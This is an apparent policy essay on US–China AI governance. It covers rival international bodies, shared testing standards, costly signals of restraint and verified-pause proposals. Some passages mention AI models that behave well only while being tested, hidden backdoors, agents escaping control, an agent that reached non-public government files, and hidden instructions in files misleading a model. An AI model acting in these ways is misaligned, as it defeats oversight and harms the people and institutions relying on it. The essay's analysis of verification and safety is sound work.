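The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies from several countries on one scale. Anthropic came first, and the three failing grades went to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which suggests that carelessness about AI is not confined to one country. But transparency helped Anthropic's grade, so a careful company that kept its methods secret could do badly.

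None of this amounts to verification. The US government can read DeepSeek's policy and test any model the company publishes, but it cannot tell whether the committee has ever rejected a release, how wide the documented safety margin was, or what DeepSeek runs on its own servers. The Chinese government can find out whether American companies have hired auditors, but it may never see what the auditors found. Even honest results could mislead both governments if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves well only during the test.

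A suspicious government can also explain its rival's rules without assuming good intentions. DeepSeek published its policy three months after American agencies accused it of industrial-scale distillation, and Trump signed the accord while resisting calls for AI safety laws. But each government can expect some of these rules to hold without believing in the other's goodwill. A company has a selfish reason to keep its agents from escaping, because they may damage its own systems and customers first. It has much less incentive to withhold a profitable model whose dangers would fall mostly on foreigners.

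### Fewer visits, and the objections to meeting

Researchers who could explain these rules to each other now face more obstacles. When the two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that Washington might detain them to gain leverage. Two months later Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said his department would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 of them. Cai, the Fudan scholar, has warned both countries against using AI security to justify restrictions on scientific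 exchange and the movement of talent.

Organized dialogues have still continued, and Li thinks they have intensified. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum went to Fudan to compare the two countries' rules for advanced AI. But a few dozen invited experts cannot replace the thousands of students and engineers who would otherwise get to know each other by working together.

One objection to the dialogues is that they can leak useful knowledge. A good test of a model's hacking ability also helps a developer improve that ability, and methods that make a model follow instructions also make it a better product. The reported Chinese travel advice suggests that Beijing has a similar worry. Discussing definitions and red lines gives away almost nothing, but sharing detailed test questions or training methods could save a competitor months of work.

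Another objection is that the talks serve as cover for inaction. Members of China's network of AI safety institutions, launched in February 2025, could talk about cooperation abroad while nothing changed at home, and American companies could cite dialogues and accords to avoid laws. Li writes that Western researchers have to consider whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or a message from the state. Two of the network's members are agencies with direct government ties. Li's answer is that Washington should treat the talks as a source of intelligence about Chinese thinking. On that view, government ties make a Chinese expert less independent but more worth listening to, because the American side learns something even from a rehearsed position.

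In the Cold War, annual naval reviews built trust between officers without changing what their governments thought of each other. The AI dialogues may be doing the same for scientists. Xiao's centre has hosted the Chinese side of the Brookings talks since 2019, so she has had an unusually good view of what regular meetings can achieve. She still came to think that strategic trust between the governments is unrealistic.

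## Rival institutions and standards for everyone else

Most countries develop neither the leading AI models nor the chips that run them. Their hospitals, banks and ministries buy from the American ecosystem, the Chinese one or both, so their governments have to decide how much to rely on two suppliers that distrust each other. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the United States and China each launched a group for these countries to join.

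### The Shanghai organization

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian members, alongside Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* includes Indonesia, Malaysia, Kenya and South Africa. No major Western democracy joined. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

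Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. His most concrete offer that week was 5,000 training places over five years for developing countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If China gave them all to WAICO's other 28 members, each would get about 36 a year. Chinese open-weight models are much more useful to these countries, but anyone can download them without joining WAICO.

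WAICO seems to ask little of its members in return. The aims that Xinhua reports do not commit them to a particular rule or supplier. But members do give China a forum to host and some legitimacy for its claim to speak for poorer countries. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. Chinese diplomats usually argue that the UN should lead, but WAICO is outside the UN system.

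### Pax Silica

The American group, Pax Silica, aims to secure the supply chains for everything AI needs, from minerals and electricity to chips and data centres. The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Britain founded it on 12 December 2025 by signing a declaration that AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence* describes as non-binding. Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies* (2025) quotes the State Department as saying that the group "is not about isolating others". Members also promise to protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern", a term that in American usage includes China.

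By June 2026 Pax Silica had 24 members, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026). That month 35 countries endorsed a looser statement, the AI Opportunity Partnership, and by October 54 had, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The statement's signatories favour light regulation and plan to explore jointly exporting "our AI stack", meaning chips, networks, models and applications that work together (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*).

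Members can expect joint investments, research projects and quicker customs checks for AI goods shipped through Panama. In return, Washington wants help with enforcement. In San Francisco on 15 November 2026, ten members, fewer than half, signed a further declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. They reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their policies on sensitive technology and proposed five working groups, including one on AI security.

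Membership does not guarantee access to American technology. A day after Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration, Washington released its rule on rented computing power, which requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Singapore. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department had made Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside". Anthropic said the department feared that the models could fall into the wrong hands, but the order also covered citizens of America's closest partners. A Japanese official could be sure that Washington meant Japan no harm and still doubt that a Japanese company would have access to the same American model next month.

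This also weakens the American offer of "real AI sovereignty". Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected global governance in favour of such sovereignty at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A country has more control over an open-weight model on its own computers than over an American service that a US government department can switch off.

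### The United Nations

The UN offers these countries a forum that neither rival controls. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue in which all governments can take part (WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*). Neither can make binding rules. Semafor's *UN Security Council meets to discuss AI risks* (2025) quotes a researcher at Chatham House, a British think tank, who called the decision "a symbolic triumph" but expected the bodies to be "mostly powerless". The panel could still be useful to governments with no testers of their own, which need someone other than the seller to explain what a model can do.

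Pakistan's technology minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, raised this problem at the dialogue's meeting in Geneva in July 2026. DNA News Agency's *AI systems must be developed* reports her complaint that the ability to assess AI "remains concentrated in the countries where the technology is developed". She supported making countries' rules compatible, but not as a way for a few countries to impose theirs on others.

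On 23 September, France convened a Security Council meeting on AI. Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident. Amodei set out his sequence of narrow bans, verification and global alerts, and asked for common tests of whether a model could escape control or assist misuse. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. He also proposed secure channels for governments, operators of vital infrastructure and engineers to warn each other about new weaknesses.

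Altman's channels would include countries that the US–China incident channel leaves out. The same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June and reached non-public files (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). The promises Washington and Beijing have made about their own channel don't require them to tell Australia anything.

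Pakistan's foreign minister warned the council that governments must not use safety as a pretext for the "denial of technology" to others. Roytburg reads this as criticism of American chip controls. The June order to Anthropic may be a better example, because the Commerce Department justified it by the danger of misuse, and it cut off every foreigner at once. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, has its own interests here. Safety also does sometimes require denial, and few governments would want a model that could design a biological weapon to be on sale everywhere. Pakistan is worried about who decides when denial is justified. If a country had to show by an agreed test that a model was too dangerous to export, buyers would have some way to tell whether it was acting out of caution or for commercial advantage.

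Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest. His company had defended itself in July with a Chinese open-weight model after American ones refused to help. He suggested that companies should have to share complete records of what their agents did in such incidents. His case for open models is strong for a country that fears being cut off, because nobody can withdraw a model it has already downloaded. The case is weaker on safety, because attackers can download the same model and remove its safeguards. One successful defence does not show whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models, and Hugging Face has a commercial interest in them because its business is built on hosting them.

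Kratsios opposed any global regulatory scheme and wanted the council to share best practices instead. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more cross-border cooperation. The meeting ended without an agreement, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

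### Testing once for many buyers

Countries that can use each other's evidence can reduce the harm from divergence without a global regulator. They first need common test methods that fix the questions, settings and scoring. Settings, such as the filters in Concordia AI's shutdown test, can greatly change a result. In November 2024 a network of government AI safety institutes, which did not include China's, announced the results of its first joint testing exercise (U.S. Department of Commerce).

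Once laboratories use the same method, governments can agree to accept reports from each other's laboratories, provided an independent body has checked that those laboratories are competent. Under this arrangement, called mutual recognition, 20 countries that each want the same ten models tested could run ten evaluations between them instead of 200. A government has to trust the foreign laboratory, but not the foreign government's intentions. A laboratory in a third country might be acceptable to both Washington and Beijing.

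Governments already accept each other's security certificates for computer products under an arrangement called the Common Criteria. About 30 countries take part, including the United States and Malaysia but not China. Members don't have to accept certificates above a fairly modest level of scrutiny, and they can make exceptions for national security. Countries would probably do the same with AI, sharing routine results and repeating the tests that matter most to them.

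A shared incident format would make accident reports comparable across countries, as common methods do for test results. Every report would give the model's version, what the model did, who was harmed and whether the model was still running. Without an agreed format, one country might file its incident as a medical error and another might file its own as a security breach, and neither would notice that the same model had caused both.

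ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. Both American and Chinese experts work on the committee responsible for it. To earn a certificate, an organization has to assess the risks of its AI systems, put named people in charge of them, monitor the results and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor checks the organization's procedures, but the certificate does not establish that any particular model is safe.

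*Calls grow for cooperation on AI safety guardrails* (Zhu, 2026) quotes the entrepreneur Nand Mulchandani, who compares common AI standards to the ones that let a mobile phone work abroad. The comparison suggests that a shared standard can make equipment compatible without making governments trust its maker. American, European and Chinese companies wrote the 5G standard together, and Huawei's equipment follows it, but the United States, Britain and Australia still barred Huawei from their 5G networks.

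### A hospital in Almaty

Suppose a hospital in Almaty, Kazakhstan, wants AI to turn doctors' notes into summaries for patients going home. It buys access to an American model that runs on the developer's servers, and pays a supplier to install a Chinese open-weight model on the hospital's own computers. Staff test both on 1,000 old notes with the names removed. The American model leaves out an allergy or gets a dose wrong in 20 summaries, and the Chinese model does so in 30.

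The American model looks better, but if the two models were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. If five hospitals used the same method and found the same error rates over 5,000 notes, that probability would fall below one in 500. A common method could therefore let the hospitals establish a difference in accuracy that none of them could establish alone.

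| What the hospital wants to know | Can it use someone else's result? |
|---|---|
| **Errors in summaries of Russian notes** | Yes, for the same version and settings |
| **Errors in summaries of Kazakh notes** | Mostly the method, since few foreign laboratories have Kazakh medical records |
| **Whether instructions hidden in a file can mislead the model** | Partly; the hospital also has to test its own record system |
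| **How the developer manages risk** | Yes, from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| **Whether doctors notice the model's mistakes** | No, this depends on the hospital's staff |
| **Whether the model has a backdoor** | Only if a tester finds one; a clean result proves little |
| **Who could obtain patients' records** | No, this depends on the law and on where the model runs |
| **Whether the model will still be available next year** | No, this is a political judgement |

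Foreign test results apply only to the version tested, so the hospital could ask the American developer for a month's notice of each update and repeat a short test before accepting it.

No laboratory can settle the last two questions in the table. American courts can order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. The hospital can keep its records away from both governments by running the Chinese model on computers with no outside connection. This also gives it a backup if Washington orders another cut-off like the one in June. Having two suppliers costs more, because the hospital has to test both models and teach its staff the typical mistakes of each, but it does not have to trust either government very much.

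Suppose an update then makes the American model leave allergies out of its summaries more often. If the hospital in Almaty reports this in a shared format, a hospital in Nairobi or Tokyo that uses the same version can check its own summaries that day.

### Many ties or two blocs

In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) argues that overlapping institutions create a resilient order without uniform rules. His team at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from bodies as different as NATO and the African Union. They found similar priorities, such as accountability and data protection, although they had expected fragmentation. If rivalry blocks one forum, he argues, countries can use another, and priorities that arise from shared problems will outlast negotiated deals. He calls different methods with the same result "functionally equivalent". To make AI transparent, for instance, the Asia-Pacific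 forum APEC relies on officials to approve a system before it is used, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them.

In *Global cooperation on AI governance under way*, Singh (2026) reports his team's comparison of the topics in national AI strategies, which more than 70 countries have published since 2016. The strategies of EU members resemble each other, as do those of Latin American countries, and Spain's has much in common with both groups. The American and Chinese strategies do not cluster with any other country's, so judging by these documents, the world has not divided into two camps.

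Both studies are about what governments write, and rules with similar wording may protect people differently. Under the APEC approach, officials in the hospital's country might approve the summarizing system without any patient knowing about it. Under the ASEAN approach, a patient would know that a machine had written her summary, but perhaps nobody would have checked it. Governments that want to treat such rules as equivalent should compare how many errors people find and correct under each.

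The opposite fear is that the new groups will become rival blocs. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed, though Xiao reports that some in Washington see it as China's response to Pax Silica. Even if WAICO did not begin as a response, the two groups could still divide countries. A Pax Silica working group might draw up a list of trusted suppliers, and members might then require public hospitals to buy from those suppliers. Chinese developers left off the list would lose those hospitals as customers and have less reason to cooperate with local testers. WAICO could respond with its own test standards, leaving hospitals with less shared evidence for comparing the two countries' models.

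This argument is strongest for chips, because Washington can attach conditions to a licence, including who else may use the equipment. Turbov's argument is strongest for test methods and incident reports, which a country can share with one side without depriving the other of them. Countries could easily end up with common tests and separate supply chains.

Some countries already belong to both sides' institutions. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 (Kemelova, 2026, *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy*) and signed the WAICO agreement about three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, travelled to Shanghai and praised China's leadership. Kazakhstan is the only WAICO founder among the 21 Pax Silica members that The National names. Kenya, another WAICO founder, was a founding member of the network of safety institutes that Washington launched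 in 2024. ASEAN works with the United States on compatible standards and with China on Xi's governance initiative. The United States, China, Russia and the EU all signed the New Delhi summit's non-binding declaration, according to MeriTalk.

Most of these ties have caused little difficulty so far, since a country can attend two sets of meetings without disappointing either host. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco declaration, which emphasizes enforcement. It borders China and Russia, so the United States has an obvious reason to ask it to stop American chips from crossing those borders. Kazakhstan would then have to act against two fellow members of WAICO or disappoint the United States.

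## How a leading state could show restraint

A hospital in Almaty can guard against an unreliable supplier by paying for a second one, but the Chinese government could not protect itself so easily if the United States were about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive advantage as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Even if the American government had no wish to abuse this advantage, Beijing could not be sure of that and might prefer to fight while it still had a chance.

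The political scientist James Fearon, whose theory of signals Patell and Guest adapt, doubts that AI could give any country such an advantage over a nuclear power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a much better missile shield would not stop a government from smuggling small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

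Karl Mueller of the research organization RAND replies in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe. A Chinese leader who wrongly thought America would soon be invulnerable would have the same reason to strike first. Mueller adds that Beijing may not want to strike at all. It could let the Americans develop the technology, then copy it and try to make better use of it.

### Why a promise is not enough

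Beijing would learn nothing from an American president's promise never to use AI to threaten China's survival. An aggressive government would make that promise as readily as a restrained one, to avoid being attacked before it was ready. Beijing would need a costly signal in Kydd's sense, one that only a restrained government would be willing to send.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways to make a signal costly. A government can sink costs, by paying for something now, or tie its hands, by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these differ in when the government incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does next. That allows four combinations, so Quek added installment costs, which a government incurs later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs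 now but can recover. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost because they are expensive to build but make a war less costly if the government carries out its threat to fight.

Fearon and Quek wrote mainly about threats. Patell and Guest use the same ideas to ask how a state could make a believable promise not to attack.

### The game and its four signals

The game has two players, a leading state and its rival. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It moves first by choosing how costly a signal to send. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game in a war that hurts both sides. If the rival waits, the leader gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it to dominate the rival. The rival would rather fight a war than be dominated. Only an aggressive leader gains from dominating.

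| Signal | When the leader pays | Example from AI | Does it separate the two types? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later, if it breaks its promise | A law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike with AI weapons | Only if an aggressive leader would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused |
| **Sunk costs** | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI models respect other countries' sovereignty | Never |
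| **Installment costs** | Later, whatever it does | The yearly cost of continuing that work | Never |
| **Reducible costs** | Now, but it recovers the payment if it keeps its promise | AI chips held in a country that can seize or destroy them | On the same condition as tying hands |

Suppose war has a payoff of -4 for each side, and peace without domination has a payoff of 0. If an aggressive leading state dominates its rival, it gets 10 and the rival gets -20. The rival should wait rather than go to war only if it sees at most a one in five chance of domination, because its expected loss from waiting is then no more than its loss from war.

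A restrained leader would accept up to 4 in sunk costs to prevent a war that costs 4. An aggressive leader would accept up to 14, because preventing the war also preserves its chance to gain 10. An aggressive leader would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so the rival can't learn from it which type of leader it faces. The same arithmetic applies to installment costs.

Tying hands can work better. If the penalty for breaking the promise is 3, an aggressive leader still gains 7 by breaking it, so both types make the promise and the rival again learns nothing. If the penalty is 12, an aggressive leader would lose 2 by dominating, so it holds back. The rival can then safely wait, but it still doesn't know which type of leader it faces, so the penalty prevents a war without creating trust.

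The promise reveals the leader's type only if an aggressive leader refuses to make it. Suppose an aggressive leader is so afraid of its rival catching up that it would lose 6 by leaving its advantage unused. If the penalty is 15, it would lose 5 by making the promise and breaking it, or 6 by keeping it. It would lose only 4 by fighting now, so it makes no promise. A restrained leader does promise, so the rival can tell the two apart. In this version of the game, the rival then trusts the restrained leader but attacks the aggressive one.

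### Finding a large enough penalty

Damage to America's reputation would probably be too small to deter it from breaking a promise to a rival. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for doing so if the country gained by it. Other governments could do little to punish a country that dominated them.

A law on war powers would make breaking a promise carry more serious consequences at home, but only if Congress worded it carefully. One 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. That definition could exclude a first strike by AI-controlled drones, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

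The chips in the table could be a more tangible penalty. The United States would keep a large number of them in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If it attacked China, the host could seize or destroy them. Chips would work better than money because the United States could keep using them while leaving them there indefinitely. If it deposited money to be returned on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait to get the money back and then attack. But Washington has just tightened its control over who uses American chips abroad, so it seems unlikely to leave many of its best ones where it could not protect them.

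Quek's experiments give some reason to take reducible costs seriously. He asked 1,707 American adults whether an imaginary country would carry out a threat to go to war over territory. Reducible costs made the threat more believable even when low, while the other three kinds helped only when high. It is unclear whether officials judging a promise of restraint would react the same way.

Patell and Guest also consider making domination impossible instead of just less attractive, for example with AI models that refuse to help with it. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. The models would also have to refuse to help build successors that lack the same limits, and China would need evidence that the United States wasn't hiding other models.

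### How far signals can go

Patell and Guest think it would be difficult to credibly reassure Beijing if it were very confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. Doing so might take both a major policy effort and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which Beijing is unsure whether the United States would gain such an advantage and whether it would want to use it.

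In the game, this uncertainty means that a small reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose China sees an 80 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that America would then get it, and a 40 per cent chance that America would then abuse it. The overall risk of domination is about 22 per cent, just above the 20 per cent at which China should attack. A signal that lowered the chance of abuse to 35 per cent would bring the overall risk just below that threshold. Even a modest penalty might achieve this, because it would deter aggressive governments that had only a little to gain.

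### Osgood's small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood wanted rivals to begin much earlier and with much smaller steps. In the early 1960s he proposed a strategy of graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983) gives ten rules for it. A country keeps its ability to retaliate, announces a small conciliatory step in advance and invites the rival to respond however it likes. It then takes the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If not, the country continues with steps of about the same size. Each step should be easy to verify.

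Osgood's main example is from 1963. On 10 June President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere unless another country did so first. Five days later Khrushchev welcomed the decision and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The exchanges continued until November. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Osgood thought attitudes on both sides had clearly warmed, but he was judging his own theory. The Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier had also given both leaders a strong reason to reduce tensions.

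In Patell and Guest's game, a rival would learn little from small steps, because an aggressive leader could easily take them while it waited for its advantage. Small steps make more sense as the start of a series in which each side gradually risks more, as in Kydd's theory and to some extent in Gorbachev's concessions. But the series works only while the rival can still respond to a betrayal, so the United States would have to begin before its lead became decisive.

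Osgood also warned against mixing conciliation with threats, because each makes the other less believable. American policy constantly does this, for instance by combining chip controls with the incident channel, which makes any broader American reassurance harder to believe.

### Reassuring Beijing about its own rule

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and Grace Werner argue in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) that the United States should reassure China's leaders that it does not mean to use AI to destabilize their rule. If those leaders feared that it did, they might neglect safety, invade Taiwan sooner, attack the chip supply chain or combine China's AI companies into a single national champion. Brundage and Werner also want Washington to fix security flaws in open-source software on a large scale, which would protect people in both countries. In Fearon's terms,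 this spending is a sunk cost, but an aggressive American government would also have good reasons to fund it.

The two governments would have to agree on what such a promise covered. A president could promise that American agencies would not use AI to stir up dissent in China. But an American chatbot that answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre also weakens the Communist Party's control of information, and many Americans would object if their government tried to stop it from answering. Beijing might not accept a distinction between the American government and American companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

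There would be opposition in Washington too. The 2026 National Defense Strategy says the United States can have "a decent peace" on terms that China could also accept. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, dismisses this claim as empty. Patell and Guest answer the charge that restraint is a concession by arguing that it serves American interests. The United States would give up the option of destroying a rival's sovereignty in return for a lower risk of a terrible war. They point out that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory during the Cold War.

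### After an election, or after the advantage arrives

China might believe the current president and still worry about the next one. In the example with a penalty of 15, a leader who became aggressive after making the promise would break it, because breaking it would lose 5 and keeping it would lose 6. The rival should therefore attack at the start if it thinks the chance of such a change is more than one in five. If each new president had a 10 per cent chance of being aggressive, the chance of at least one aggressive president would be 19 per cent after two changes of president and 27 per cent after three.

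A penalty above 16 would restrain even a leader whose aims had changed, so China would not need to trust every future president. Laws are also harder to reverse than speeches, and regular talks could give China some warning that American aims were shifting. These measures don't help much if power itself changes a president's aims, since the warning might come too late.

The advantage could also make the penalty trivial. If AI made the United States many times richer, the country might hardly miss chips that are valuable today. It could also use its new weapons to take them back. Patell and Guest reply that this would require attacking China and the host country at once, before the host could destroy the chips. They also suggest holding the collateral until long after American AI passes an agreed level. China could use that time to catch up or negotiate, so the promise would not have to last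 forever.

### When the rival misreads restraint

Osgood worried that a large, sudden concession would look like a lack of confidence and encourage aggression. He therefore advised starting small and keeping the ability to retaliate, to limit the harm if a rival misread the concession.

The rival may also not believe the signal. In an experiment described in *Quick on the Draw*, Americans saw another country as hostile when it mobilized a small part of its army, but did not see it as conciliatory when it removed even a large part. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, find that people tend to accept signals that fit their existing beliefs and dismiss those that don't. If Chinese officials react like this, the United States would have to do far more to reassure them than to alarm them. Some reassurances could also cause alarm. For instance, new congressional oversight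 of secret AI weapons might suggest that such weapons were close.

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. He proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but he would rely mainly on resilience, such as dispersed data centres and much stronger cyber defences. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience, along with ways to counter a rival's AI weapons.

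Resilience reduces the need for trust because a country that can survive a mistake about its rival can wait. If better defences cut China's loss from domination from 20 to 10 in the game, China could tolerate a two in five chance of domination instead of one in five. Those defences would have to be China's, however, and American strategists naturally concentrate on their own. Leaving China able to defend itself would be a good signal under Fearon's theory, because a restrained United States would lose little by doing so and an aggressive one would lose a great deal.

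## Proposals for a verified pause

Under a verified pause, the United States and China would each stop developing more powerful AI and check that the other had stopped too. Both governments could remain suspicious of each other, whereas signals reassure Beijing only if they change what Chinese leaders believe about American aims. The two countries have not negotiated any such agreement, but researchers who expect superintelligence soon have worked out two in detail.

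### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, released *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario about an agreement called Plan A. The forecasters recommend the plan but do not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030. They let AI improve under a shared limit until 2035, when it matches the best human experts in every field. They then pause development for five years to work on safety and resume it in 2040.

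The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *Plan A*, explains in *Introducing Plan A* how the two governments would keep track of AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, so the governments could order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and could send auditors to watch. *Plan A* estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. Every chip would then go to a licensed data centre that the other country's auditors could inspect.

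AI companies would also have to publish their research, including how they train their models and what runs on their research computers. Conversations with customers would stay private. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that public records would expose cheating faster than visiting auditors could. If auditors came once a month, staff who wanted to break the rules would have a month between visits to do it.

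Plan A also prepares for the agreement to collapse. Chips would keep accumulating while it lasted, so a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033. Plan A therefore proposes that each country be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. New chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without firing missiles at anyone's home territory. Patell and Guest similarly suggest leaving chips abroad as a penalty for breaking a promise, but under Plan A both countries would do it.

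### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

A draft treaty from November 2025 would stop AI development sooner and for longer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think developers are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence before they build it. The treaty would last until someone learns how to control superintelligence, potentially for decades.

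The proposal would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train a new model on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the upper limit but only 18 days to reach the lower one. A small secret site could therefore complete a run that needed approval, but a forbidden run would take unreasonably long unless the owner linked the site to many others.

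The United States and China would lead the treaty through an executive council, but nearly every other country would have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Plan A would publish research so that everyone could look for dangerous work, while the treaty would forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Alexander fears that a very long pause would collapse, citing the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Scher and colleagues accept a long pause because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable.

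### Counting chips and checking what they do

Neither design relies on a single method of verification, because each method leaves something out.

| Method | What it could show | What it could miss | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip inventories** | How many chips factories made and who bought them | Smuggled chips | Sales records do; a shared register does not |
| **Inspections** | That declared chips are present and stay there | Undeclared sites, and what the chips are computing | Yes, if governments grant access |
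| **On-chip monitoring** | Where a chip is, and eventually what kind of work it does | Older chips without the feature, and tampering | Location checks partly; checks on the work not yet |
| **Network monitoring** | Whether a data centre is training a model or only running one | Messages hidden in permitted traffic | Prototypes only |
| **Intelligence** | Large secret sites, from satellite images, power use or spying | Small or well-disguised sites | Yes |
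| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Secret projects and banned research | Anything that insiders are afraid to report | Yes, but protection is uneven |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to check that none were removed. On-chip location checks, like those proposed for export controls, would require fewer visits.

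Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of computing between training and running models among the things that can be verified now or in the near future, but "now" is too optimistic for rivals who expect each other to cheat.

One approach is to limit the traffic between racks of chips. A model in use mostly receives and sends text. When many racks train a model together, they must keep exchanging changes to its parameters, which takes far more data. At a limit of 10 megabytes a second, a rack could send more than a million words every second, but it would need 28 hours to send one byte for each parameter of a trillion-parameter model. A cheat could compress the changes or send them less often, so the limit would slow secret training but not rule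 it out.

Auditors could also check the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a network tap to every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The tap computes a fingerprint of the data that passes, a short code that would be different if anyone altered the data. An auditor can later ask for the data behind any fingerprint, and the operator cannot substitute an innocent file.

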